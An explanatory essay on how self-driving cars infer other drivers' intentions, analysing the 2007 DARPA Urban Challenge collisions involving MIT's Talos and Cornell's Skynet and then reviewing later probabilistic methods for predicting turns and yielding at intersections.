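Four hours into the race, Talos was waiting at a stop line to drive straight on into Texas Avenue. Odin approached on the crossing road, intending to turn into the same avenue, and Talos yielded to it. Then Odin stopped as it entered the intersection. Talos's software calculated that the time to contact was now infinite, and Talos pulled out. Odin also moved off, accelerated faster and got ahead, and Talos braked and swerved hard to the left. Odin completed its turn and Talos followed it down the avenue, without DARPA intervening.

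Time to contact is distance divided by speed, so it rises as a car slows. For a car 20 metres away, it is 2 seconds at 10 metres per second and 20 seconds at 1 metre per second. If the car is stopped, the time is infinite, so the check gives no reason to wait for it.

The change can also be very sudden, as in the earlier example, where the gently braking car stops five metres short of the conflict point.

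| Seconds of braking | Distance to conflict point (m) | Speed (m/s) | Time to contact (s) | Result with a nine-second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 3.0 | Wait |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 2.3 | Wait |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | Wait |
| 4.8 | 5.04 | 0.4 | 12.6 | Go |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite | Go |

The result changes from "wait" to "go" about 0.3 seconds before the car stops, when it is five metres from the conflict point. If its driver then pulls away at 2 metres per second squared, it will reach that point in 2.2 seconds. A second car that sets off at the same moment with the same acceleration takes 3.9 seconds to travel the 15 metres it needs to clear the intersection.

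A car that has just stopped at an intersection is very likely to move again soon. Its driver may have stopped to let the other car go first, or only to check for traffic before turning. The two stops look the same at that moment, and in both cases Talos's software treated the road as empty.

The turn-taking rule didn't help either, because it seems to have covered only vehicles already at another entrance when Talos arrived, and Odin came later. The check for moving obstacles in the intersection did not apply to a stopped car.

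Something similar happened an hour and twenty minutes later. Talos was waiting to turn left when Ben, coming the other way, stopped at the intersection. The time to contact went to infinity, and Talos began its turn. Ben then started to enter the intersection as Talos crossed in front of it. This time Talos did not react, because Ben was far to its right, outside the path the software was checking, and moving so slowly that the software classed it as a static obstacle. Ben stopped again and Talos completed the turn.

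Boss's extra margins might not have prevented this. The added standard deviation covers errors in measuring speed, and the one-second delay covers a car that briefly drops out of the sensor data. Both could fail to account for a car that stops for two seconds and then sets off. Boss did have one advantage, because its software kept classing a car in traffic as a dynamic obstacle while the car was temporarily stopped.

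Human drivers are more wary of stopped cars. In the first incident, the driver of Ben's chase car had to pass Skynet, which had paused in the wrong lane. The driver went up onto the kerb instead of passing in front of Skynet, although Ben had just shown that there was enough room on the road. Fletcher and colleagues take this as a sign that people avoid driving into the path of an occupied vehicle, even a stationary one.

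### The collision in the parking zone

The collision between Caroline and Talos had a different cause. Three hours into the race, both cars were in a parking zone, an open area without lanes, and Talos was heading for an exit near Caroline. Caroline was stationary at first, then drove slowly towards Talos. Talos's software still classed Caroline as a static obstacle and kept planning a path through the gap between Caroline and a fence, which narrowed as Caroline advanced. Talos made an emergency stop too late to avoid contact, and Caroline retired from the race shortly afterwards.

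Talos's software treated an object as moving only if its speed was above 3 metres per second (11 km/h), which is faster than most cars drive in a parking area. The team set the threshold this high because fixed objects can seem to move as a car passes them and its viewing angle changes. The software did not predict the motion of objects below the threshold, and it usually kept a margin of only 30 centimetres around them. A car moving at 1 metre per second would cross that margin in 0.3 seconds.

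Caroline may have been partly at fault. Leonard and colleagues could not explain why Caroline kept advancing with Talos directly ahead, or why it didn't use the free space on the other side. They report that Talos generally had no trouble around human-driven cars, and that the problems came up around other robots at low speed. They suspect the cause was assumptions the team had built in to satisfy DARPA's rules, and that simulating several robots together might have exposed them. The team had considered building such a simulation but ran out of time.

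## 2007: the collision between Talos and Skynet

The remaining incident on the MIT–Cornell list happened four and a half hours into the race, half an hour after Talos's close call with Odin. Talos and Skynet collided at low speed where George Boulevard joins Main Circuit, an oval road that the robots had to lap after each part of a mission. Both cars had minor scrapes and finished the race. The two teams then compared their data logs, so there is a record of the collision from each car.

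### From the outside

Skynet reached the junction first, with its chase car behind it and Talos behind the chase car. Skynet paused, drove about two car lengths onto Main Circuit and stopped. It reversed over the stop line, stopped, went forward a car length and stopped again.

Meanwhile Talos passed the chase car on the left, waited beside it while Skynet reversed, and then drove up to the stop line. From there it pulled out to Skynet's left as if to overtake. Once alongside, it turned right, close in front of Skynet, which had just set off again. The cars collided near Skynet's front left headlight.

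Even with the logs, some details are inconsistent. Fletcher and colleagues write that Skynet reversed about three car lengths in their description of the scene from outside, but one car length in their description of its software.

DARPA's director said officials had not determined which team was at fault for the collision, according to MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007). But John Leonard, who led the MIT team, told the magazine that both teams agreed Caroline was at fault for the near miss in which it turned across Talos's path.

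### Inside Skynet

Skynet's stops were caused by the way its software estimated lane edges, not by other traffic. The software joined the GPS points in DARPA's map with straight lines to form a polygon for each lane. This worked well on straight roads, but on a sharp turn the polygon could leave out a large part of the real lane. At the entrance to Main Circuit, concrete barriers close on the right also took up much of the polygon.

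The path planner searched for a smooth path ten times a second. It traded off factors such as tight bends, harsh acceleration and low speed, but the path could never leave the polygon or come closer to an obstacle than a set minimum.

In an invented example, the lane edge is 2.7 metres from the barrier, and a car 2 metres wide must stay half a metre from the barrier, which leaves 20 centimetres to spare. If noise in the laser data makes the barrier appear 25 centimetres closer, no path meets the limits and the car brakes, even though nothing on the road has changed. Skynet's lasers and radars also produced more false readings within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, so a narrow corridor made errors more likely and more disruptive. Skynet stuttered at this corner several times during the race.

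The longer stop came from an error in tracking. Skynet's software had to work out which sensor readings belonged to which object, and also where each object was. The Cornell team split this into two factors:

p(*N*, *X* | *Z*) = p(*N* | *Z*) · p(*X* | *N*, *Z*)

*Z* is all the sensor readings so far, *N* is the assignment of readings to objects, and *X* is the objects' positions and velocities. For the first factor, the software kept a set of random guesses and weighted them by how well they fitted the data. For the second, it tracked each object as if the assignment were correct. A wrong assignment could therefore create a nonexistent object, which the software would track until it had enough evidence to delete it.

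As Skynet entered Main Circuit, one of these phantom obstacles appeared in its lane and the car braked hard. The phantom lasted about two seconds, but it affected the path limits long enough for the software to classify the lane as blocked. That triggered a recovery routine, which ran ten times during the six-hour race. This time, the routine reversed the car to get a better position for the turn.

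The routine relaxed the limits in steps. After the reverse, the software ignored small obstacles and Skynet set off again, but small laser errors soon left it without a path. The software then dropped the lane limits too but still found no way past the barriers. The team had ruled out a second reverse, to prevent an endless loop, so the software started a timer and waited.

Talos was already driving behind Skynet. Just as Talos pulled out to overtake, a slight change in the laser data happened to open a path, and Skynet drove forward.

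Skynet's software ignored Talos at this point. The traffic monitor ignored it because it was outside the lane polygon. Skynet's own path no longer had to stay inside that polygon, but the software apparently still used the polygon to decide which other vehicles mattered. The path planner ignored Talos because it was not blocking the path ahead. The lasers on Skynet's sides scanned vertically, so they gave only a rough position for a car alongside and no speed.

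### Inside Talos

Talos should have been queuing behind the chase car. Its software represented the road as a map of costs, which were low inside lanes and high outside them. Where two lanes ran side by side, the software removed the high-cost strip between them. George Boulevard narrowed from two lanes to one shortly before the junction. The software correctly stopped drawing the second lane there, but it kept lowering the costs beside the first, which made that lane 3 metres too wide on the left.

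Talos stopped behind the chase car, found room on the left and squeezed past. It did not enter its passing mode because, according to Leonard and colleagues, the software treated the chase car as a fixed feature at the side of the road, such as a tree or barrier.

Talos's next goal was a point on the stop line. Talos braked when Skynet reversed onto the line, then drove up to it when Skynet moved forward again. There it checked for traffic from the left on Main Circuit, as its rules required. Nothing was coming, so the software moved the goal to the exit of the junction, and Talos set off around Skynet.

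On an ordinary stretch of road, Talos's software put a buffer zone behind a vehicle in its lane. Talos could enter the zone only if it had room to stop beyond it, so in practice it queued behind the vehicle. The team omitted these zones for obstacles inside junctions because they expected those obstacles to be signposts, traffic islands and overgrown trees. Skynet was inside the junction, so the software put no buffer zone behind it.

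Talos's software also classed Skynet as a cluster of fixed objects. Skynet was travelling at 1.5 metres per second, half the minimum speed at which the software counted an object as moving, so the software did not predict its motion, just as it had not predicted Caroline's in the parking zone.

The team set this threshold because the tracker's speed estimates were very noisy. The tracker grouped laser returns into chunks up to 35 centimetres across, joined nearby chunks into objects, and compared each object's outline from one frame to the next, 15 times a second. An object moving at 1.5 metres per second shifts by 10 centimetres between frames. But if Talos's own motion brings one more 35-centimetre chunk of a wall into view, the wall appears to grow by 35 centimetres between frames, equivalent to a speed of more than 5 metres per second. The software averaged its estimates over time, but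 noise could still hide the real motion of a slow object.

### The last second

Talos was now driving between the edge of the lane on its left and Skynet on its right. Talos had to turn right to join Main Circuit at a shallow angle. As Skynet moved forward, the gap closed until Talos's planner could not find a path that ended in a safe stop. The planner then made an emergency plan to brake as hard as possible while using the steering from the last good path, which pointed right, towards Skynet.

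| Time | Skynet | Talos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s before contact | Front lasers begin to track Talos as a moving object | |
| 0.55 s before | | Planner finds no safe path; speed about 2 m/s |
| 0.5 s before | Talos is too close to track; software assumes it keeps its speed and heading | |
| 0.4 s before | | Car is coasting; DARPA pauses it by radio |
| Contact | Has not changed speed or heading | Speed 1.5 m/s |
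| 0.75 s after | | Car is at rest |

DARPA's pause came 0.15 seconds after Talos's software had abandoned its path, so human supervision came too late to help. The impact pushed Talos about 30 centimetres forward and to the left.

Fletcher and colleagues consider the collision inevitable once Skynet had begun tracking Talos, because there were barriers on Skynet's right and Talos was closing in on its left. Skynet could not have steered clear, but it might still have braked. At a steady 1.5 metres per second, it would have travelled 1.5 metres in the last second before contact. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared after a 0.3-second delay, it could have stopped in about 0.8 metres, about 70 centimetres before the point of contact. With Skynet stopped, Talos would probably have got past. But to brake in time, Skynet's planner would have had to predict that Talos would turn in,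 and it made no such prediction.

### How far this was an error about intent

The joint analysis lists three contributing factors: difficulty matching sensor data to objects, failure to anticipate vehicle intent, and too much emphasis on lane limits compared with distance from other vehicles. It also lists seven software faults. Six of them fall under the three factors, one in each car for each factor.

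| Contributing factor | Fault in Talos | Fault in Skynet |
|---|---|---|
| Matching sensor data to objects | Could not track slow-moving objects | Created phantom obstacles |
| Anticipating intent | Did not expect an active but stationary car to move | Did not allow for the motion of a car beside it in the junction |
| Lane limits | Lane limits restricted its path too tightly | Lane polygon made the drivable corridor too narrow |

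The seventh is the bug that widened Talos's lane. Fletcher and colleagues see it as a gap in testing and the other six as the results of hard trade-offs.

Leonard and colleagues give intent more weight. They say the root cause was a failure to anticipate unexpected behaviour from a stopped or slow-moving robot. The other incidents support this explanation. Talos also had trouble when Odin and Ben stopped and then set off, and when Caroline crept forward, and the lane bug did not contribute to any of these incidents.

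A later project, *Tightly Integrated Perception and Planning in Intelligent Robotics*, puts more weight on perception. It attributes the near misses and small accidents of the Urban Challenge to small perception mistakes that spread into the planners. This explanation fits Skynet's behaviour well, since Skynet stopped and reversed because of an object that wasn't there. It also partly fits Talos's behaviour, because a car has to recognise a vehicle before it can infer what its driver means to do, and Talos's software classed obstacles only as fixed or moving.

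There was also little intent to infer, at least in the sense of a driver deciding whether to yield. Skynet stopped because its planner had no path, not to give way, and it went when a path appeared. Whether the planner had a path depended on small variations in laser data that Talos could not observe, so no method of inferring intent could have predicted when Skynet would start.

Skynet's route, however, was easy to predict. Main Circuit was one-way, so a car halfway through the turn from George Boulevard could only go the same way as Talos, and the two paths had to merge just beyond the junction. Talos needed to predict only that Skynet would probably start moving at some point and then need the same stretch of road, not when it would start.

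The collision is therefore an intent error only in a loose sense, because neither car had an estimate of the other's intention to get wrong. It is also weak evidence about how well a car can infer human intentions, since no human was driving either car. Fletcher and colleagues remark that neither car drove in a way that was "sensible" to a human driver. Few people would reverse out of a clear junction in good weather, so a model of ordinary human drivers would probably have failed to predict Skynet's behavior too.

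### What might have prevented it

Without the lane bug, Talos would have queued behind the chase car and avoided this collision. But the bug explains only this incident, and the effects of the more general changes are less certain.

If the speed threshold had been lower, at 1 metre per second, Talos's software would have counted Skynet as moving and marked a no-go area in front of it. Fletcher and colleagues expect that Talos would then have yielded. But Skynet was standing still when Talos set off around it, so no threshold would have changed that decision. A lower one could only have made Talos react earlier once Skynet moved. The no-go area would also have been only half as long at 1.5 metres per second as at 3.

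A lower threshold would also have produced more false alarms. A wall seen through a narrow gap can look like an approaching car, and a car that brakes for such things becomes unpredictable to the traffic around it. Skynet's trouble began when it braked for an object that did not exist. Both teams were dealing with the same kind of noisy data. Cornell's tracker sometimes produced false objects, while MIT's avoided most false alarms but missed slow vehicles.

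A rule against passing close in front of an occupied car would have applied when Talos pulled out, because it does not depend on the other car's speed. It would require software that recognises vehicles. After the race, the researchers ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded data. It found both Skynet and the chase car, but only in a fraction of the frames, and it also falsely detected vehicles in trees and background clutter.

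Even a perfect detector would not show whether a car was occupied. Fletcher and colleagues point out that Skynet looked much like the parked cars Talos had driven past in the qualifying rounds. Its position should have counted for more than its appearance, since people rarely park in the middle of a junction. Skynet had also just reversed onto Talos's goal and driven off again, a clue that it was not a fixed object. Several other teams kept a "was moving" flag on stationary objects they had seen move. Such a flag might have helped Talos if its tracker had registered Skynet's slow movement.

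The rule would also have to expire at some point. Talos normally waited ten seconds behind a stationary vehicle before it tried to pass, and Skynet's software could wait several minutes before resetting itself. If Skynet had stayed still, the rule might only have delayed the same manoeuvre, unless it also made Talos leave more room.

Fletcher and colleagues suggest that an emergency plan should prioritise avoiding a collision over staying in the lane. The road was one-way, so crossing the line on its left posed little risk to Talos. At 2 metres per second it would have travelled about a metre in the last 0.55 seconds, which left little room to steer clear, but it could have stopped turning towards Skynet. Softer lane limits might have helped Skynet more. If leaving the polygon had been penalised instead of forbidden, Skynet might have completed the turn without stopping, and Talos would not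 have caught up with it there.

But the teams set strict limits because one of the qualifying tests required the robots to get into their lane quickly to avoid heavy oncoming traffic. The lane bug also loosened Talos's limits by 3 metres, which let it get past the chase car. Softer limits are safe only if the car can detect what is on the other side of the line.

### What the human drivers did

The chase driver who mounted the kerb had faced a similar choice with the same car three and a half hours before the collision. Fletcher and colleagues treat that episode as evidence that people generally prefer to keep out of an occupied car's path.

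This is a lot to conclude from one driver. The driver knew that Skynet was a robot and had just found it on the wrong side of the road, which would make most people careful. DARPA had also paused Skynet, though the driver may not have known that. Drivers routinely pass in front of occupied, stationary cars at four-way stops because they believe the other driver is waiting for them. The chase driver had no such belief about Skynet, and Talos had no reason for one. People seem to keep clear when they cannot tell why a car has stopped, which would make the preference a response to uncertain intent.

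The other observation comes from the people who drove the traffic cars, who were professional stunt drivers according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007). DARPA reported at a debriefing that these drivers found it unnerving not to be able to make eye contact with the robots, and had started watching the robots' front wheels for signs of what the robots would do.

Fletcher and colleagues see eye contact as an important way for drivers to reach a shared understanding at close quarters. But the pedestrians in Leeds, Athens and Munich mostly did without it, and the stunt drivers managed without it for six hours. There is no record of how often the stunt drivers read the wheels correctly.

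Wheels are worth watching because their angle shows where a car will go and their rotation shows early that it has started to move. A car that pulls away at 2 metres per second squared moves only 25 centimetres in the first half second, which is hard to see from the front, but a wheel with a radius of 35 centimetres turns about 41 degrees in that time. However, the wheels of a stationary car do not show when it will start, and this made Skynet hard to predict.

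### The proposed remedies and their limits

Fletcher and colleagues recommend finding vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by tracking anything that moves. Leonard and colleagues likewise suggest using cameras together with lidar. But the detector test on Talos's data shows that recognition by appearance was unreliable at the time, and Fletcher and colleagues say such detectors struggle to find vehicles from every angle.

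They also suggest richer maps, which could record whether a car can drive on the shoulder, how close the oncoming traffic is, and what kind of barrier separates the lanes. A planner could then decide how firmly to keep to the lane at each spot. On Main Circuit, the map would have shown that there was no oncoming traffic to avoid. It is difficult to make such maps accurate enough for safety-critical decisions. Even the race map, which covered a small closed course, contributed to Skynet's trouble because its points were too sparse to describe a sharp turn.

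The most ambitious proposal by Fletcher and colleagues is that vehicles should transmit their intent to each other by radio, an idea that researchers later developed. A car would make very cautious assumptions about other vehicles by default and relax them for any vehicle that had announced its plans. They note that the radio link may be unavailable and that an attacker could block it. Many vehicles would also lack the equipment for years, and some would send inaccurate data.

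Skynet's software could switch from waiting to driving within a tenth of a second, so a message about its immediate plan could have been out of date almost as soon as Talos received it. A message identifying Skynet only as a live vehicle heading for Main Circuit would have been more useful, because that stayed true throughout.

Fletcher and colleagues see little alternative to keeping a wide area clear around a vehicle that sends no message. They argue that even with perfect vehicle detection, sensors and models can recover only a vehicle's current trajectory, which is not enough to predict when it will stop or start. This is fair for Skynet, whose next move depended on noise in its own sensors, but too pessimistic for human drivers, because the way they slow down or creep forward gives some indication of what they will do next.

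## From 2008: estimating intent from speed and position

After the Urban Challenge, several research groups began to treat intent as a hidden variable that no sensor measures but that makes some movements more likely than others. In *Evaluating Risk at Road Intersections by Detecting Conflicting Intentions*, Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán (2012) named intention estimation as one of the main problems left for intelligent vehicles, citing the joint MIT–Cornell analysis of the collision. Most of these researchers wanted to warn human drivers, but a self-driving car has to make the same estimate.

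### Updating a belief

Suppose an autonomous car has the right of way and another car is approaching on a side road. Based on how drivers usually behave there, the autonomous car initially assigns a probability of 0.7 to the other driver yielding. The other car then reaches a point where most yielding drivers have begun to brake, but it has not braked. In this invented example, the probability of not having braked by that point is 0.2 for a driver who intends to yield and 0.6 for one who does not.

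Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each intent by the probability of the observation under that intent, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(yield | no braking) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 / 0.32 = 0.44

If the car fails to brake at the next check too, the same calculation starts from 0.44 and gives 0.21. Each failure to brake is three times as likely from a driver who won't yield, so it divides the odds of yielding by three, from 7:3 to 7:9 to 7:27.

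This treats the second observation as independent evidence, which it often isn't. Sensors take ten or more readings a second, and a driver who is not braking now will probably not be braking a tenth of a second later, whatever the intent. Counting ten such readings as independent would lower the belief to about 1 in 25,000 within a second. *Generic Driver Intent Inference based on Parametric Models* (Liebner, Ruhhammer and colleagues, 2013) avoids this by averaging the evidence from 14 readings, taken over 1.4 seconds, into a single observation.

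The calculation also assumes that drivers never change their minds. A hidden Markov model instead lets the hidden state, here the driver's intent, switch between steps with a fixed probability, and each state produces observations with its own probabilities. If the intent can switch with probability 0.1 per step, the belief in the example never falls much below 0.05, however long the driver goes without braking. If the driver then brakes, and each braking reading is twice as likely from a yielding driver, the belief passes one half after three readings. Without switching, it would take 15 such readings to recover from 1 in 25,000. However, allowing switches also makes the belief jump more readily when a reading is wrong.

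### Speed compared with a model of each manoeuvre

Drivers slow down for a turn, so an observer can work out how a driver would have driven for each possible manoeuvre and see which version fits the recorded speed. Lidström and Larsson tried this in 2008, but their estimator needed too much computing to run in real time, according to Liebner, Klanner and colleagues (2013), in *Velocity-based Driver Intent Inference at Urban Intersections in the Presence of Preceding Vehicles*. Their own version uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for a driver's acceleration:

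acceleration = *a* · [1 − (*v*/*u*)⁴ − (*g*/*d*)²]

Here *a* is the strongest acceleration the driver uses, *v* the current speed, *u* the desired speed, *d* the distance to the car ahead and *g* the desired distance. For a turn, *u* drops before the bend. The comfortable speed is the square root of the product of the bend's radius, which the map gives, and the sideways acceleration the driver accepts. On a bend with a 12-metre radius, a driver who accepts 2 m/s² slows to 4.9 m/s, and one who accepts 3.5 m/s² slows to 6.5 m/s.

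The estimator combines nine driving styles with four intents: going straight, stopping at the light, turning right, and turning right but stopping at the pedestrian crossing. For each of the 36 combinations, it simulates the last second and compares the result with the measured distance and speed. In the earlier example, the car covers 10 metres in the next second if its driver goes straight on at 10 metres per second, or 9 metres if the driver slows to 8 metres per second for a turn. If the car has covered 9.2 metres and slowed to 8.4 metres per second, those measurements are about 2.8 times as likely if the driver is turning than if the driver is going straight, using the error margins that Liebner and colleagues chose. Speed contributes a factor of 2.3 and distance a factor of 1.2.

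The recordings cover four drivers making 165 right turns and 80 straight crossings at one junction with a traffic light. Turning drivers could be distinguished by their speed from roughly 15 to 25 metres before the pedestrian crossing. Those who were going to stop for pedestrians could be told apart from other turning drivers only in about the last ten metres. When a car was stuck behind another that was slowing to turn, every combination of route and intent to yield predicted the same low speed, so the estimate rightly remained uncertain until the leading car had gone.

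The later study tested the approach on 12 other drivers at five new junctions, estimating intent three seconds before the car would reach the conflict point. From speed and lane position alone, it recognised 97 per cent of 155 right turns but mistook 30 per cent of 244 straight crossings for turns. Adding the indicator cut those false alarms to 2 per cent. But the drivers knew they were in a study and used their indicators diligently, whereas a German motoring club had found that drivers leave them off in about a fifth of turns. When Liebner and colleagues edited the data so that no driver ever indicated, the estimator found only 67 per cent of the turns, with almost no false alarms. Adding the direction of the driver's head raised that to 75 per cent, but a system inside the car measured it, which would be much harder to do from another vehicle.

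### Compliant and violating drivers

Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues (2011), in *Behavior Classification Algorithms at Intersections and Validation using Naturalistic Data*, tried to predict only whether an approaching driver would stop. They studied a junction with traffic lights in Christiansburg, Virginia, and classed drivers who ran a red light as violators. Radar had recorded about three million approaches by drivers who did not know of the experiment. The researchers identified 1,673 violators and 13,724 drivers who stopped at yellow or red, and used 400 of these tracks in their tests. Each method had to predict whether the driver would stop when the car was 1.6 seconds or 10 metres from the junction, whichever came first, to leave time for a warning.

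One method was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes of labelled examples and places it as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. It used distance, speed and acceleration over the last four readings, and a Bayesian filter combined its successive classifications into a probability for each class. The other method trained two hidden Markov models, one on compliant drivers and one on violators, and compared how probable a new car's latest readings were under each. This method also used the deceleration the car would need to stop in time, *v*² / (2*x*), where *v* is the speed and *x* is the distance left. At 10 metres per second that is 1.7 m/s² from 30 metres away and 5 m/s² from 10 metres.

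| Method and setting | Violators caught | Compliant drivers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, stricter | 84.7% | 7.1% |
| Support vector machine, looser | 89.8% | 11.2% |
| Hidden Markov models, stricter | 67.7% | 9.0% |
| Hidden Markov models, looser | 94.6% | 11.2% |

The hidden Markov models did better only at the looser setting. With 400 tracks, a difference of one or two points is just a few cars. A journal version, *Driver Behavior Classification at Intersections and Validation on Large Naturalistic Data Set* (Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues, 2012), reports significant improvements over three traditional methods.

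Even a 7 per cent false alarm rate is high if few drivers are violators. If ten drivers in every thousand ran the light, the stricter support vector machine would catch eight or nine of them and wrongly flag about 70 of the others, so roughly eight in nine alarms would be false.

Part of this carries over to junctions without lights. A stop sign also has a line where the car should halt, and the deceleration needed to stop there does not depend on why the driver must stop. But many drivers roll through stop signs after checking for traffic, and a classifier trained on red lights would probably flag them. It would not flag a driver who stops properly and then pulls out in front of another car. Data for a test at stop signs already existed. In *Live Stop-Controlled Intersection Data Collection*, Doerzaph, Neale and colleagues had recorded how drivers approached six stop-controlled junctions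 in Virginia.

### Turn prediction with lane maps

An estimator tuned to one junction may fail at another. To avoid this, *Turn Prediction at Generalized Intersections* (Tang, Khokhar and Gupta, 2015) uses a detailed lane map to describe each car's motion by its distance from the lane centre, its angle to the lane and its distance to the junction. A driver about to turn left tends to drift and point left wherever the junction is. The team collected 375 usable tracks with one instrumented car at six junctions, three with lights and three with stop signs, and kept a fifth of the tracks for testing.

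Researchers compared hidden Markov models and a support vector machine with a dynamic Bayesian network, which tracks several linked hidden quantities over time. Their network included the driver's route, lane, steering and acceleration, so it could also use the rule about which turns each lane allows.

| Position of the car | Hidden Markov models | Support vector machine | Dynamic Bayesian network |
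|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m before the junction | 79.1% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| At the junction | 77.0% | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| 2.8 m past it | 84.6% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| 5.6 m past it | 90.8% | 96.8% | 97.4% |

Guessing would be right 54 per cent of the time, because some junctions offered only two routes and some lanes only one. With about 75 test tracks, the two best methods differ by fewer than two tracks at 2.8 metres. Tang and colleagues put the warning time at 1.6 seconds, but that is true only because the cars were moving slowly, covering the 2.8 metres at an average of 1.75 metres per second (6 km/h). A car approaching at 8 metres per second would cover that distance in about a third of a second.

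### What a driver means to do and what the rules expect

A car's route does not show whether it will wait. Lefèvre's group, at the French research institute Inria and the carmaker Renault, worked on this problem for several years, starting from a common false alarm. In *Modelling Dynamic Scenes at Unsignalised Road Intersections*, Lefèvre, Laugier and colleagues (2011) describe a car pulling away from a stop sign while another approaches fast from the right on the main road. The first car's motion fits a left turn, into the other's path, as well as it fits a harmless right turn. A person watching would assume a right turn, but a system that judges each car separately gives the two turns even odds, finds a high risk and warns both drivers.

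Traffic rules can serve as evidence of a driver's intent. Suppose a car's speed and position make left and right turns equally likely, but turning left into the gap in traffic would break the rules. If 1 driver in 20 would turn left anyway and the other 19 would turn right, the odds become 19 to 1 for the right turn, and the system doesn't warn. If neither turn would be legal, the odds stay even and the system still warns. The drawback is that the warning comes later when a driver does turn left illegally, because the system detects the turn only once the car's position and heading rule out a right turn.

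In *Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety*, Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán (2013) used a dynamic Bayesian network to estimate each car's path through the junction, the driver's intention (go or stop) and the expectation (whether the driver should go or stop, given the rules and the other cars). The system treats a driver who intends to go when expected to stop as a danger, without needing to predict any trajectories.

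The software sets the expectation to stop for a car at a give-way line by projecting every car forward to the junction at its present speed and finding the first car with priority that would arrive after it. The gap is the time between the two arrivals. French law requires drivers to yield and to make sure there is no danger, but it does not specify how long a gap must be, so the researchers relied on studies of the gaps drivers accept. For left turns across oncoming traffic, they used a Bay Area study by Ragland and colleagues, which gives an expectation to stop of 0.85 for a gap of 4.1 seconds and 0.15 for a gap of 8.6 seconds. For a car approaching a stop sign, the expectation to stop is 1 until the car reaches the line.

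If the driver's last intention matches the expectation, meaning what the rules now require, it stays the same at the next step with probability 0.9. If it conflicts, going and stopping are equally likely. Each intention has a typical speed profile, which the software adjusts for the bend and for how fast this driver has been going, so that it does not mistake a fast driver for a reckless one.

Such a network has no exact solution, so the software uses a particle filter. Like Skynet's tracker, it keeps a set of weighted guesses, here 400 guesses about the whole scene. After each measurement, it redraws the set to favour the guesses that fit best. The risk for a car is the weighted share of guesses in which its driver should stop but means to go. If that share passes 0.3 for any car, the system warns the drivers.

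This threshold takes less evidence to reach than it seems. If a driver ought to stop and the measurements favour neither intention, the hand-set probabilities alone make the estimated chance that the driver means to go settle at one in six. The alarm then goes off if the measurements are only about twice as likely from a driver who is going as from one who is stopping.

#### How well it worked

In simulation at a two-way stop, the system detected all 240 collisions at least 0.6 seconds ahead, and 80 per cent of them at least two seconds ahead. It raised no false alarms in 240 safe crossings, but the cars in those crossings always passed the conflict point at least three seconds apart. Real drivers often cross safely with smaller gaps, which the simulation did not cover.

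On average, the warning came about a second earlier when a driver ran the stop sign than when a driver stopped and then pulled out in front of a car with priority. Approach speed indicates that a driver is going to run the sign, but a stopped car gives no indication that it will pull out until it accelerates. All the warnings that came less than 1.5 seconds ahead involved left turns across oncoming traffic. No line on the road marks where drivers should wait to make this turn, so they make it in many different ways.

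In their earlier study, Lefèvre and colleagues examined which of 320 simulated collisions a warning could still prevent. They counted a collision as avoidable if the car had time to brake to a halt at 7 m/s², allowing 0.4 seconds for the system to respond and, for a warning, another 1.4 seconds for the driver to react.

| Action | Driver ran the stop sign | Driver stopped, then pulled out |
|---|---|---|
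| Brake the offending car automatically | 88.4% | 98.2% |
| Warn the offending driver | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Brake the car with priority automatically | 75.2% | 30.3% |
| Warn the driver with priority | 20.7% | 3.0% |

In these scenarios, an autonomous car that follows the rules normally has priority, and it cannot brake the other car. The third row is therefore the closest to its position, and the figure there is only 30 per cent. That is probably too low. Under these assumptions, a car at 50 km/h takes 2.4 seconds to stop, but it travels only about 19 metres in that time, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. Detection 1.4 seconds before the collision would therefore be early enough to stop short of the other car, yet the study counts that collision as unavoidable.

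The researchers also took two cars to a T-junction with a give-way line. The cars sent each other their position and speed by radio ten times a second. In 90 runs, drivers pulled out in a way they felt was dangerous, and each time the warning came early enough for the warned driver to brake. But the warned drivers were expecting the alarm, and the drivers with priority had been told to stay below 40 km/h. The system gave no false alarms in 20 safe runs, but that would not be surprising even if it gave one in every ten safe runs on average.

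### Drivers who have not seen the other car

In Lefèvre's model, a driver who means to go may be reckless or may not have noticed the other car. Hamlet and Crane (2015), in *Joint Belief and Intent Prediction for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles*, separate the two by estimating what the other driver thinks is on the road as well as what the driver wants to do. For example, a driver at a stop sign who wants to turn left will wait after seeing the autonomous car but pull out if the road seems empty.

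In their model, the other driver either has a rough idea of the autonomous car's position or does not know it is there. If a building or another vehicle blocks the view, the driver cannot notice the car. With a clear view, the chance of noticing it is 5 per cent in each tenth of a second, or 40 per cent within one second and 79 per cent within three. A particle filter estimates the other driver's intent and awareness together from the movements of that driver's car. If the most likely explanation is a left turn by a driver who thinks the road is clear, the autonomous car brakes as hard as it can.

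Hamlet and Crane simulated 1,000 encounters at a T-junction, with the autonomous car travelling at about 48 km/h. The other car cut in 417 times, and the system predicted every case. It also braked needlessly in 13 of the 347 cases where the other driver yielded, because in those 13 the driver noticed the autonomous car and stopped only at the last moment. The system avoided 98 per cent of potential collisions, and nine still happened. A planner that braked only once the other car had entered the autonomous car's lane avoided 47 per cent.

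That planner is a weak baseline, and the simulated drivers seem to have followed the same rules that the estimator assumed. The test shows that the filter can recover a hidden false belief when its model of the driver is right, but not how often real drivers fail to look or whether 5 per cent is near the true rate.

### Hand-set probabilities and late evidence

Researchers chose many of the numbers in these models by judgement. Lefèvre and colleagues set their 0.9 by hand and say it should ideally come from data. Such choices can change the result a lot. If the probabilities of not braking in the first example were 0.3 and 0.5 instead of 0.2 and 0.6, the belief after two observations would be 0.46 instead of 0.21. It would be hard to say which pair is better without recordings from that junction.

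The models also use few intent classes. Aoude and colleagues use two, Tang and colleagues use three, and Lefèvre's model has only "go" and "stop" besides the choice of path. A driver who creeps forward to see past a parked van doesn't fit "go" or "stop" well.

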